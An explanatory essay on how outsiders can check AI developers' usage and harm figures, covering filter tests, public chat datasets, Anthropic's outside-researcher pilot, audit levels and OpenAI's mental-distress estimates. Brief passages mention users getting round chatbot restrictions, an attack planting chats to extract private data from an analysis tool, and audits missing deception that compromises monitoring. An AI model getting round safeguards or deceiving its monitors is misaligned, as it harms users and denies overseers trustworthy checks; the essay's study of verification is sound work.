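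The Observatory pooled seven existing datasets, whose contributors had agreed to share their chats, instead of collecting new conversations. The combined data has 24,521 conversations containing 85,633 turns, where a turn is one prompt and its reply. About 5,000 people took part between 2023 and 2025, using 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

Its most quoted finding concerns a filter that Anthropic uses in the Economic Index to select work-related conversations. The Observatory's researchers applied the filter to their own pool. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that it would remove 48% of the conversations and cut personal and sensitive use disproportionately. The test is clever because an outsider can run it without access to Anthropic's data, by reproducing the filter and applying it to conversations that Anthropic had no part in choosing.

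Second-hand summaries give 2.4% and 5.66% as the lower figures for sexual content and harassment, two of the kinds of use affected, but disagree about what these figures measure. Some describe them as the rates among the Observatory's conversations that pass the filter, and others as Anthropic's own results. MINT Research's description fits the first reading better but isn't conclusive.

If the lower figures come from the Observatory's own filtered conversations, the filter caused the whole drop, because the users, models and classifier stayed the same. If they are Anthropic's results, the gap also reflects every difference between Claude's customers and the 5,000 people in the pool, so nobody could say how much of it the filter explains.

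Filtering conversations can greatly change a measured rate. Suppose that 10% of the conversations in a hypothetical sample are sexual, and a filter removes 48% of the sample. If only 2% of the remaining conversations are sexual, the published rate is a fifth of the true one, even though every conversation is labeled correctly. The sexual conversations that remain make up about 1% of the original sample (0.52 × 2%). The filter therefore removed sexual conversations equal to about 9% of the original sample, which means about 19% of the removed conversations were sexual (9 ÷ 0.48).

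The Observatory's pool is also too small to give reliable rates for most individual developers. Spread evenly, 24,521 conversations would give each of the 52 models about 470. At a rate of 2%, each model would have about nine cases, and chance alone could easily produce anything from four to sixteen. The conversations are surely spread unevenly, so the estimates would be better for the most popular models and worse for the rest. The pooled rates are more stable, but they depend on how many conversations each of the seven datasets contributed, so they aren't rates for chatbots in general. If one dataset had a harassment rate of 10% and another had 1%, an equal mix would give 5.5%, while a mix with four-fifths from the first would give 8.2%.

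### Scope or concealment

Guo writes that, according to AI researchers, developers release only the data they want the public to see. Developers alone do decide what to release, but the 48% figure is weak evidence that Anthropic is hiding anything, because the Economic Index is designed to measure work and roughly half of what people say to chatbots is unrelated to work.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), by another research team, got a similar result with its own filter, which classed about 53% of about 1.67 million conversations as not relevant to an occupation. The two projects seem likely to have used some of the same public datasets, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. However, OpenAI also classed most ChatGPT messages (73%) as non-work. A work filter that removed only a tenth of general chatbot conversations would be much more suspicious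 than one that removed half.

Anthropic has also published findings about personal use in the Index. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) measured whether people used Claude for personal, educational or work purposes. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people tend to ask for the news in the morning and that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. Given these findings, it seems unlikely that Anthropic wanted to hide personal use. Anthropic also cannot have applied the filter to every analysis in every edition, so the 48% applies at most to the analyses that used it. Anthropic published its study of disempowerment, which deals with some of the most sensitive conversations, outside the Index.

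The complaint still has some merit, because a long series on work, with only occasional papers on everything else, leaves readers thinking that people mostly use Claude for work. Longpre's version of the criticism, that no single company report gives a complete account, is easier to defend than an accusation of concealment.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) doubts that developers' reports reflect the many romantic and erotic conversations with chatbots that journalists and researchers have documented. It suggests that companies may have put erotic conversations into a broad category with a name like "Content Creation and Communication". The filter test cannot address this suspicion. Readers can at least ask about a documented filter, but they cannot tell what is inside a category that is too broad. Outsiders could test the suspicion fairly easily by sorting conversations already known to be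 erotic into a developer's published categories and seeing where they end up.

A fair comparison would need the same scope on both sides, as when Cavallo compared supermarket prices with INDEC's figures for food and household goods alone. Researchers could take the Observatory's Claude conversations, keep only those that pass the filter, and compare them with the Index for the same months. This would test whether the Index is accurate about work. A mismatch would be far more damaging to Anthropic than the 48%, because it would concern what the Index is meant to measure.

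The other version of the comparison would leave the data on both sides unfiltered. Anthropic would have to publish the share of all its consumer conversations that contain sexual content or harassment, using definitions that outsiders could apply to their own samples. It would also have to say whether it was counting conversations, messages or users. For now, the Observatory gives good reason not to cite the Index as evidence about harm, but much less reason to think that Anthropic has misreported anything.

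### WildChat and its heavy users

Even a perfectly matched comparison is only as reliable as the outside sample. Researchers collect conversations in several ways, and each misses a different group of people.

The best-known collection is WildChat, which OpenAI used to test its message classifier. WildChat's creators ran a free chatbot on Hugging Face using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and users had to consent in two steps before using it. The first large version contains 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). WildChat misses people who had never heard of the service, were content with an existing ChatGPT account, or didn't want strangers to read what they wrote. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses WildChat and other public collections to study political conversations, but does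 not use them to estimate how many AI users discuss politics, because none is a random sample.

A few users can dominate such a service. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) used a later and larger version of WildChat, but first removed every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, to exclude one extremely prolific person. Some other users pasted whole earlier chats into their first message to get round the service's restrictions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) had 1,016,665 English conversations from the larger version after removing duplicates, then removed three-quarters of them because they opened with frequently repeated wording.

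One heavy user can seriously distort a harm rate. If one person writes thousands of violent stories about the same four characters, the rate of violent content goes up, and a margin of error calculated as if conversations were independent won't account for it. Counting users instead of conversations would help, as would capping the number of conversations included from each person.

The measured rate also depends on which copy of WildChat a researcher downloads. The full version of the larger collection has about 4.7 million conversations. Its creators removed 1.54 million of them as toxic, nearly a third, to make the public version that most people use. A researcher will therefore find little toxicity in the public version and a great deal in the full one. Neither result is an estimate of the rate for ChatGPT. Researchers often filter the data further, for good reasons. *Invisible failures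 in human-AI interactions*, which looks for conversations that go wrong without the user complaining, left out those tagged as adversarial or explicit.

### Shared links, donated histories and routed traffic

Most chatbots let a user create a public link to a conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations collected from such links on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, builds on ShareChat and has 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. Its links come from web archives and the records of services that scan web addresses, and it includes toxic replies that other collections remove.

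Shared links have a clear advantage over WildChat because they come from the products people really use. But people choose which conversations to post, which biases the sample, so *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* treats ShareChat as evidence of what users made public and draws no conclusions from it about ordinary private use. Consent is also weaker, since someone who sends a link to one friend may not expect it to end up in a research dataset. Sharetrawl accepts removal requests, but people have to know about the collection to make one.

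Researchers can also get conversations from users who request their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A ChatGPT user can obtain a full chat history this way. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes InVivoGPT, a dataset of about 138,000 conversations that 300 people obtained through such requests, an average of 460 each. The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies.

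OpenAI cannot easily refuse such requests, so this source depends less on the company's cooperation than any other in chatbot research. Whole histories also let researchers follow the same person over months or years, which unconnected chats do not allow. The participants had no reason to think about researchers when they wrote most of these messages, but they knew what their histories contained when they volunteered. Someone who had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails would probably have stayed away. A group of 300 people is also very small for studying rare harms. If one user in a thousand has a problem, the group will probably include nobody who has it.

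Other researchers pay for conversations from larger groups. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used conversations from 2,626 people in the United States who had sold their ChatGPT or Gemini histories through a data company, Measure Protocol. The Rutgers study has a panel of 73,852 members, and its published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026. A problem that affects one adult in a thousand should turn up in about 65 of these adults, if people with the problem are as willing to join as everyone else.

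Routing services handle conversations that nobody chose to donate or share. OpenRouter, one such service, passes requests from its customers' software to models from many developers. In OpenRouter's *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) analysed logs covering more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Using these logs avoids the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, and it lets one organisation measure many developers' models in the same way.

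The OpenRouter study ran its text classifier on only 0.25% of prompts, so its content analysis covers far less than the headline number suggests. The study also leaves out everybody who opens the ChatGPT or Claude app directly, which is how most people use a chatbot. Counting tokens gives most of the weight to long inputs, so a program that reads a large body of code can outweigh thousands of short personal chats. OpenRouter is also a business reporting on its own traffic, so outsiders have to trust its numbers much as they trust a developer's.

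Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* argues that public datasets lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible given how these datasets are collected. The outside researchers Anthropic let study its own usage data still tried their questions on WildChat first.

### Looking for a control case

For chatbots, the equivalent of Chile's trustworthy price index would be a company's internal logs, analysed in the same way as an outside sample. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) came nearest to this in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, using writing sessions from both Bing Copilot and WildChat. They examined what users did after their first request, such as asking for a different style or adding new material, and found that a few of these behaviours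 explained most of the variation.

This gives some support for using WildChat to study how people revise a text with a chatbot, but it provides very little evidence about rates of harm. People who want a cover letter probably ask for changes in similar ways on any service, whereas the share of users who want pornography could differ enormously between a free research chatbot and a search engine's assistant. A control case for harm would have to compare how common some sensitive use is in both sources.

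The Rutgers panel and OpenAI's reports both cover ChatGPT, so comparing them may also control for differences between chatbots. In the Rutgers panel, a classifier applied to every conversation labelled 22% as being about health. Emotional support made up a fifth of these, or about 4.4% of all conversations. OpenAI's nearest figure is the 1.9% of messages about relationships or personal reflection. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that OpenAI missed more than half of the emotional use.

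But the Rutgers project also gives a health figure of 10.2%, which counts only conversations whose main subject was health and medicine. The rate for the same conversations is twice as high under one definition as under the other. The gap between 4.4% and 1.9% is therefore no evidence against OpenAI's figure, since the two percentages cover different categories, countries and periods, and one counts conversations while the other counts messages. The figures for work differ just as much in the opposite direction. OpenAI's study implies that 27% of messages were for work, while in the Rutgers data work peaks at about one conversation in nine, in the middle of the morning. The Rutgers project assigns each conversation one of 28 main subjects, so a nurse's question about a dose would probably count as health rather than work.

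The figures also differ when people are counted instead of conversations. In the Rutgers study, health was a main or secondary subject at least once for 49% of people. Politics came up at least once for 47% of people, but in only 7.8% of conversations.

Independent data seem to support reported patterns over time better than reported levels. In the Rutgers data, health takes its largest share of ChatGPT conversations around 5 and 6 a.m., close to the hour when Anthropic found a peak in requests to Claude for sleep advice. The match is loose because the categories differ, but one would expect this sort of agreement between different products and methods if both sources reflected real behaviour. As in Argentina, though, a matching pattern does not show that the reported levels are accurate.

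Outsiders can use surveys to check usage reports without reading any conversations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes a survey in which people state their occupation, see its ten most important tasks according to O*NET, and say which they perform and which AI regularly helps them with. According to Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, Bick and colleagues compared survey answers with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft and found correlations as low as 0.10. The logs showed 0.0% use for directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43% of workers.

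It isn't clear which source is responsible for such a low correlation. Workers may misremember what they use AI for. OpenAI's consumer data leave out company accounts, where managers probably do much of their work. A classifier will label a request to shorten an email as editing, even if a manager is using the email to reorganise a department. The survey also counts each worker once for each task, while the logs count every message, so both could be accurate and still barely correlate.

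Harmless subjects could provide a proper control, at least for ChatGPT, because OpenAI has little reason to misstate how often adults ask about cooking or homework. If it published those shares for American adults on consumer plans, month by month and with its exact classification instructions, Rutgers could apply the same instructions to its panel and compare the results. The difference would be the method's ordinary error, and would serve the same purpose as the two-percentage-point error in online prices in Venezuela. Only a much larger gap on a subject such as self-harm or sexual content would then count against OpenAI's figure. However, people may be less willing to donate conversations about self-harm than about cooking, and a comparison on harmless subjects can't correct for that.

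## Outside researchers working on Anthropic's own usage data

In August 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a pilot in which three outside teams studied the company's own records of how people use Claude, instead of donated or shared conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data.

The teams came from the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, ten times as many as the AI Observatory pooled. The researchers could not read any of the conversations and had to trust Anthropic's sample and software, which limits what the pilot can prove about Anthropic's figures.

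### From a question to a percentage

The teams used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, which Anthropic has compared to Google Trends. A researcher writes a question, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, such as what task the user is working on, it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives only the categories, their descriptions and the number of conversations in each.

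One of Stanford's questions concerned how much was at stake in each conversation. Claude considered how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. It then chose one of four levels, from "ephemeral" (such as personal notes) to "high stakes" (such as a contract with legal liability), or answered that the question did not apply.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the rest of the procedure. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions, which the company ran on Claude conversations at its own expense. Anthropic staff read every cluster before handing over the results. The teams then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft, which Anthropic reviewed for accuracy.

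Stanford's and Oxford's samples came from the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. All the conversations were from people on consumer plans, and METR's were only from those who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot excluded business customers and anyone using the API, so the researchers could not detect misuse such as fraud by someone who had built Claude into their own software.

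### First findings and their denominators

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results. In 72% of conversations, people directed the work while Claude assisted. About half of conversations had some friction, such as a misunderstood request, which often led people to clarify what they wanted.

Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the conversations Claude could assess involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations. But the question did not apply to 34% of conversations, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.56 × 0.66). A separate question in the same study supports this reading. It identified high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations, close to the 7.9% implied by the first question (12% of the 66% it applied to).

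Shao and colleagues make a similar slip in their abstract when they write that active teaching occurs in 67% of conversations. That figure excludes the roughly 30% of conversations in which the user was not trying to learn anything. With those included, the share is 47%. Neither mistake looks deliberate, and outsiders can correct both because the counts are public. Anthropic has also released the aggregate data from all three studies.

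In the Oxford team's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR is estimating how much time Claude Code saves. It has Claude guess how long each task would have taken without AI. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time.

### Errors that outsiders could not see

A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and outside researchers in the pilot had little chance to notice. Anthropic's teams rewrite their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside teams could not, because every new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

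They relied on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and compare them with Claude's answers. The Stanford team tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers initially matched the researchers' own 56% of the time, and the team rewrote the questions until all the answers matched on those conversations. This is a weak test because the team used the same ten conversations to revise the wording. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right only 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in twenty tries.

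The team then ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. This check could catch a question that Claude nearly always answers the same way, but not one that it answers wrongly in varied ways. Anthropic reports that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat leans towards casual use. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check any of their labels on Claude data.

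Some of these errors exaggerate harm. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic's instructions to the tool also slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore warns against using cluster sizes to measure how common harms are, and recommends multiple-choice questions instead. The advice is sound, but Anthropic could also cite it in response to any embarrassing cluster.

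The Oxford study is particularly exposed to this problem. Anthropic had tested the tool's accuracy only on the topics of conversations, and about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster. It had not tested the tool's judgments of people's emotions or Claude's behaviour, which the Oxford team studies. The same model also labels both sides of each conversation. If it labels both parties in a friendly exchange as warm, the two labels will correlate even if one is wrong.

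METR has a better check on Claude's time estimates, because an earlier study of developers had recorded how long real tasks took. The estimates correlated with those times. This supports the comparison between old and new models more than the size of the saving, since estimates that were all twice the true time would correlate just as well but would double the apparent speed-up. METR had also tried a similar method on data it controlled. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to judge 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's own technical staff, and estimated savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. In that study, METR could open a transcript or ask the colleague who had done the work.

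In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic checked the classifier's labels against usage telemetry, the records its software keeps automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. An outside team would need the same records to repeat this test.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic gave the researchers most of the clusters that described breaches of its rules, but altered or removed those that described how people got around Claude's safeguards, and explained why in each case. The affected clusters covered 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's.

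The clusters altered or removed in the Stanford study covered 4% of conversations. Losing that share hardly matters in a study of how people work, but it could matter a great deal in a study of misuse. Anthropic estimates that severe distortion of reality occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, or under 0.08%, which is less than a fiftieth of the share those clusters covered.

Shao and colleagues describe the removal differently, writing that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. That would make their data useless for measuring misuse. Anthropic's description seems more accurate, because the Stanford results still include a cluster of people who pressured Claude to overcome its refusals, and the total of 249,834 conversations is almost exactly the number Anthropic planned to sample.

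Anthropic also removed one of Oxford's questions entirely, which these percentages don't count, because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the clusters misleading. Anthropic disclosed the removal, and its explanation is quite plausible given the problems with WildChat. But an outsider can't tell a misleading result from an accurate but unwelcome one without reading the conversations.

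### Who controlled the studies

Anthropic collected the conversations, drew the samples and kept the raw data on its servers. With technical help from Anthropic, the researchers chose what to ask and defined the multiple-choice categories, while software grouped the answers to open-ended questions into clusters. The researchers had much more control than outside co-authors usually have over a company's study, because they could ask about things Anthropic had not thought to measure.

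The contracts let Anthropic review the research only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for the company. A hostile reviewer could interpret "accuracy" and "confidential information" broadly. Anthropic reports that the corrections it requested concerned descriptions of how the tool works, and there is no sign that it blocked a finding. However, it had the final say over which data to share.

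Anthropic also chose the participants, picking groups that had expertise it lacked and with which it already had relationships. This is understandable in a pilot, where things go wrong and people need to be patient with each other. But expanding the programme in the same way would introduce selection bias, because a company could avoid unfavourable studies by not inviting the researchers likely to write them.

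### Which false figures the arrangement would catch

None of the three teams set out to check a safety figure, though a future team could. At the rate of 1 in 1,300 estimated in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, a sample of 250,000 conversations should contain about 192 such cases, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 27 in either direction. A team that wrote its own definition and found 1,000 cases would have strong grounds to challenge Anthropic's figure, or at least the definition behind it.

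Under this arrangement, outsiders could therefore detect a harm figure that was low because the developer had set a high cut-off or used a narrow category. They could also detect an invented figure if the developer ran their questions honestly. Falsifying those results too would be difficult. Stanford's data include 17 sets of categories and show how they overlap, so changing one number could make it inconsistent with others, much as INDEC's false inflation rate was inconsistent with its own GDP deflator.

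But if the developer left banned accounts out of the sample, every result would still be consistent, and the outside team would repeat the developer's error. If a classifier missed half of all fraud, the outsiders would miss it too, so their figure would match the developer's, and readers would probably take the match as confirmation. Cavallo, by contrast, collected Argentina's prices himself. Under an arrangement like Anthropic's pilot, INDEC would have let him choose the categories and then calculated the averages from prices that only INDEC could see.

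### The privacy audit

Anthropic kept the conversations closed because its users had not agreed to let strangers read them. To test whether the published results could reveal anyone's identity, it gave those results to specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They could not identify any user, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

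The Imperial team tested privacy and did not examine whether the percentages were correct. Its result also depends on the threat Anthropic specified, an attacker who works only from published material. Anthropic judged planting conversations in the data to be possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that judgment. They attacked a local copy of the tool using invented medical chats and extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. They argue that the audit does not rule out their attack, and that letting in outside researchers gives more people the motive and knowledge to try it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told them about safeguards it was exploring, such as better filtering of sensitive content. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, where Anthropic samples at random from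 a huge number of conversations.

The critics favour tools that mathematically guarantee privacy, such as Urania from Google, where Kairouz works. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses Urania to study requests for AI-generated images, with differential privacy built into each stage. Such a tool would address the privacy objection better than a two-week audit can, but outsiders would still depend on the developer for the sample.

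### A proposal for proper audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information can never be enough to verify developers' safety claims. Many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and public information seldom reveals whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. They want independent experts to have deep, secure access to developers' systems, records and staff, and to publish conclusions that others can rely on. Anka Reuel, a co-author, also co-leads the AI Observatory, so support for audits does not imply that outside data are worthless.

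They propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much an audit could have missed.

| Level | Length of audit | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Careless practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
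| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

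The pilot was research, not an audit, but its researchers had to trust much of what the company told them, as auditors do at level 1. Checking a prevalence figure would require something closer to level 2, where auditors rerun some of the company's own tests. They might draw a new sample from the logs and read enough conversations to estimate how often the classifier was wrong.

For rare harms, this would mean reading thousands of private conversations. Suppose auditors were testing the 1 in 1,300 figure and had confirmed the cases that the classifier flagged. They would still need to look for cases it had missed. If they read 3,900 randomly chosen conversations that the classifier had cleared and found no missed cases, they could be 95% confident only that such cases were rarer than 1 in 1,300, so the true rate could still be nearly double the reported one.

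### Inside access or outside data

Developers have good reasons to limit access. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a detailed list of ways around a safeguard would help people defeat it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that people can extract a model's training data or copy its abilities even with ordinary access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could manage such risks by working on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies often do. They also suggest AI-written summaries for the most sensitive material, but these would bring back the pilot's main weakness unless the auditors controlled the model that wrote them.

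Goyal and colleagues measured how much access auditors need by training small neural networks to act as auditors. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's inner workings when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. That access was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to something else. The study covered access to models, not conversation logs, but usage data is probably similar, in that a large number of tallies is enough to study an honest developer but researchers need the underlying records to catch a dishonest one.

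They also suggest that developers could offer auditors one resource in place of another. Anthropic, for instance, could keep its conversations closed but let researchers run their questions several times. That would help with badly worded questions, but not with a bad sample.

The main objection to inside access is that the developer can withdraw it. Social media researchers faced this problem when Meta let academics study the effect of its platforms on the 2020 US election. Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics were unpaid and fully independent. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project throughout, discussed it in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He judged the work rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and concluded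 that it should not be a model for future collaborations.

AI developers can refuse permission too. In September 2026, a month after publishing the pilot, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Brundage and colleagues note that most evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. Several of them have a stake in their own proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI systems. One of these organisations is METR, whose review of an Anthropic risk report they count among the first level 1 audits.

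Donated conversations could make findings from inside access more trustworthy at fairly low cost. Volunteers who use Claude could give researchers their chat histories, and Anthropic could run its classifier on the same conversations. The researchers could then read the conversations and count the classifier's mistakes on real Claude use instead of WildChat. They could also check whether Anthropic's logs contained all the volunteers' conversations, including any from accounts it had since banned. The classifier's error rate for fraud would remain uncertain, though, because few volunteers would donate conversations involving fraud.

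## OpenAI's estimates of users in mental distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. Outsiders have since examined how chatbots reply to such users, but none has had the data to check OpenAI's estimate.

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for users active in a given week. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, states in which people lose touch with reality or become abnormally elated and driven. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is also 0.15% for emotional reliance, an attachment to ChatGPT that may harm a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.

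ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The three shares therefore correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together.

When OpenAI released the estimates, it also estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common after it updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October.

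| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on automated tests, August's GPT-5 to October's | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

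For suicide, the share of users is based on explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Dividing one by the other therefore won't show how many such messages a suicidal person sends.

The automated test scores probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests were built around cases that its existing models handled badly. A test made from one model's mistakes tends to overstate the next model's improvement, because the next model will make some of its mistakes on other cases. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance, but by a little under half on two older self-harm tests in the same document.

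The clinicians' ratings are more convincing because they come from people outside the company, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and presumably chose the conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new and older models. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which is modest given that two people rating at random would agree half the time.

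OpenAI does not seem to have updated the three user shares since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new estimate of how many are in distress. By September the total had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.5 million people a week, but the share may well have changed. MentalHealthBench is an open test of how well models reply in realistic mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Outsiders can use it to check the quality of replies but not the number of people in distress. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. That same month, a test found that ChatGPT's suicide alerts failed to reach parents, according to Chakarian's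 *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

### Why rare cases are hard to count

A classifier makes two kinds of error, and both affect a prevalence figure. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of unaffected users that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the share it reports:

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

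Suppose 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 0.135% of all users and wrongly flag almost 0.1%, so the apparent share of users planning suicide would be about 0.23%. Only about 57% of the flagged users would be real cases. Among 800 million users, the classifier would correctly flag 1.08 million people, wrongly flag about 800,000 and miss 120,000.

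The calculation also works backwards:

true share = (apparent share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If OpenAI's 0.15% were the raw output of this classifier, the true share would be 0.056%, or about 445,000 people. If the classifier instead raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.30%, or 2.4 million people. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it does not give the rate of false positives or missed cases, or say whether it corrected its estimates for them.

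False alarms also accumulate over a week. If a program checks each message separately and wrongly flags one in 10,000, a person who sends 50 messages that week has about a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag. That is more than three times OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning, so OpenAI must have used a more accurate program or checked the flags in a second step.

Human readers can weed out false alarms. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had one of Google's Gemini models search the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered delusions while using chatbots. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had flagged as a suicidal or violent thought. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags and 82 of the 133 violent ones, so more than a third of the violent flags were wrong, even though the team had set a strict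 cut-off to avoid false alarms. The researchers did not read all the unflagged messages, so the check gives no good estimate of how many such messages the model missed.

Checking flags by hand is much harder at ChatGPT's scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. But OpenAI could estimate a false-positive rate by having people read only a random sample of the flagged conversations.

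### How many users an outsider would need

An outsider with a perfect classifier would still need a very large sample. For a random sample, the number of users required is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected share, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. To measure a share of 0.15% to within 0.03 percentage points, so that the answer falls between 0.12% and 0.18%, a researcher needs about 64,000 users. Psychosis and mania are rarer, and the same relative precision would take about 137,000.

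If OpenAI's estimate is right, a random panel of 5,000 people, about as many as contributed to the AI Observatory, would contain on average seven or eight people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. By chance, it could easily contain anywhere from three to 13, giving a measured share of 0.06% to 0.26%, so even a true share twice OpenAI's estimate might go unnoticed.

The Rutgers panel of 65,689 adults is just about large enough. If all of them used ChatGPT in the same week and OpenAI's estimate applied to them, about 99 would show signs of suicidal planning. But a larger sample would not correct selection bias or the classifier's errors. With the invented error rates above, even a random sample of millions would produce an estimate of 0.23%.

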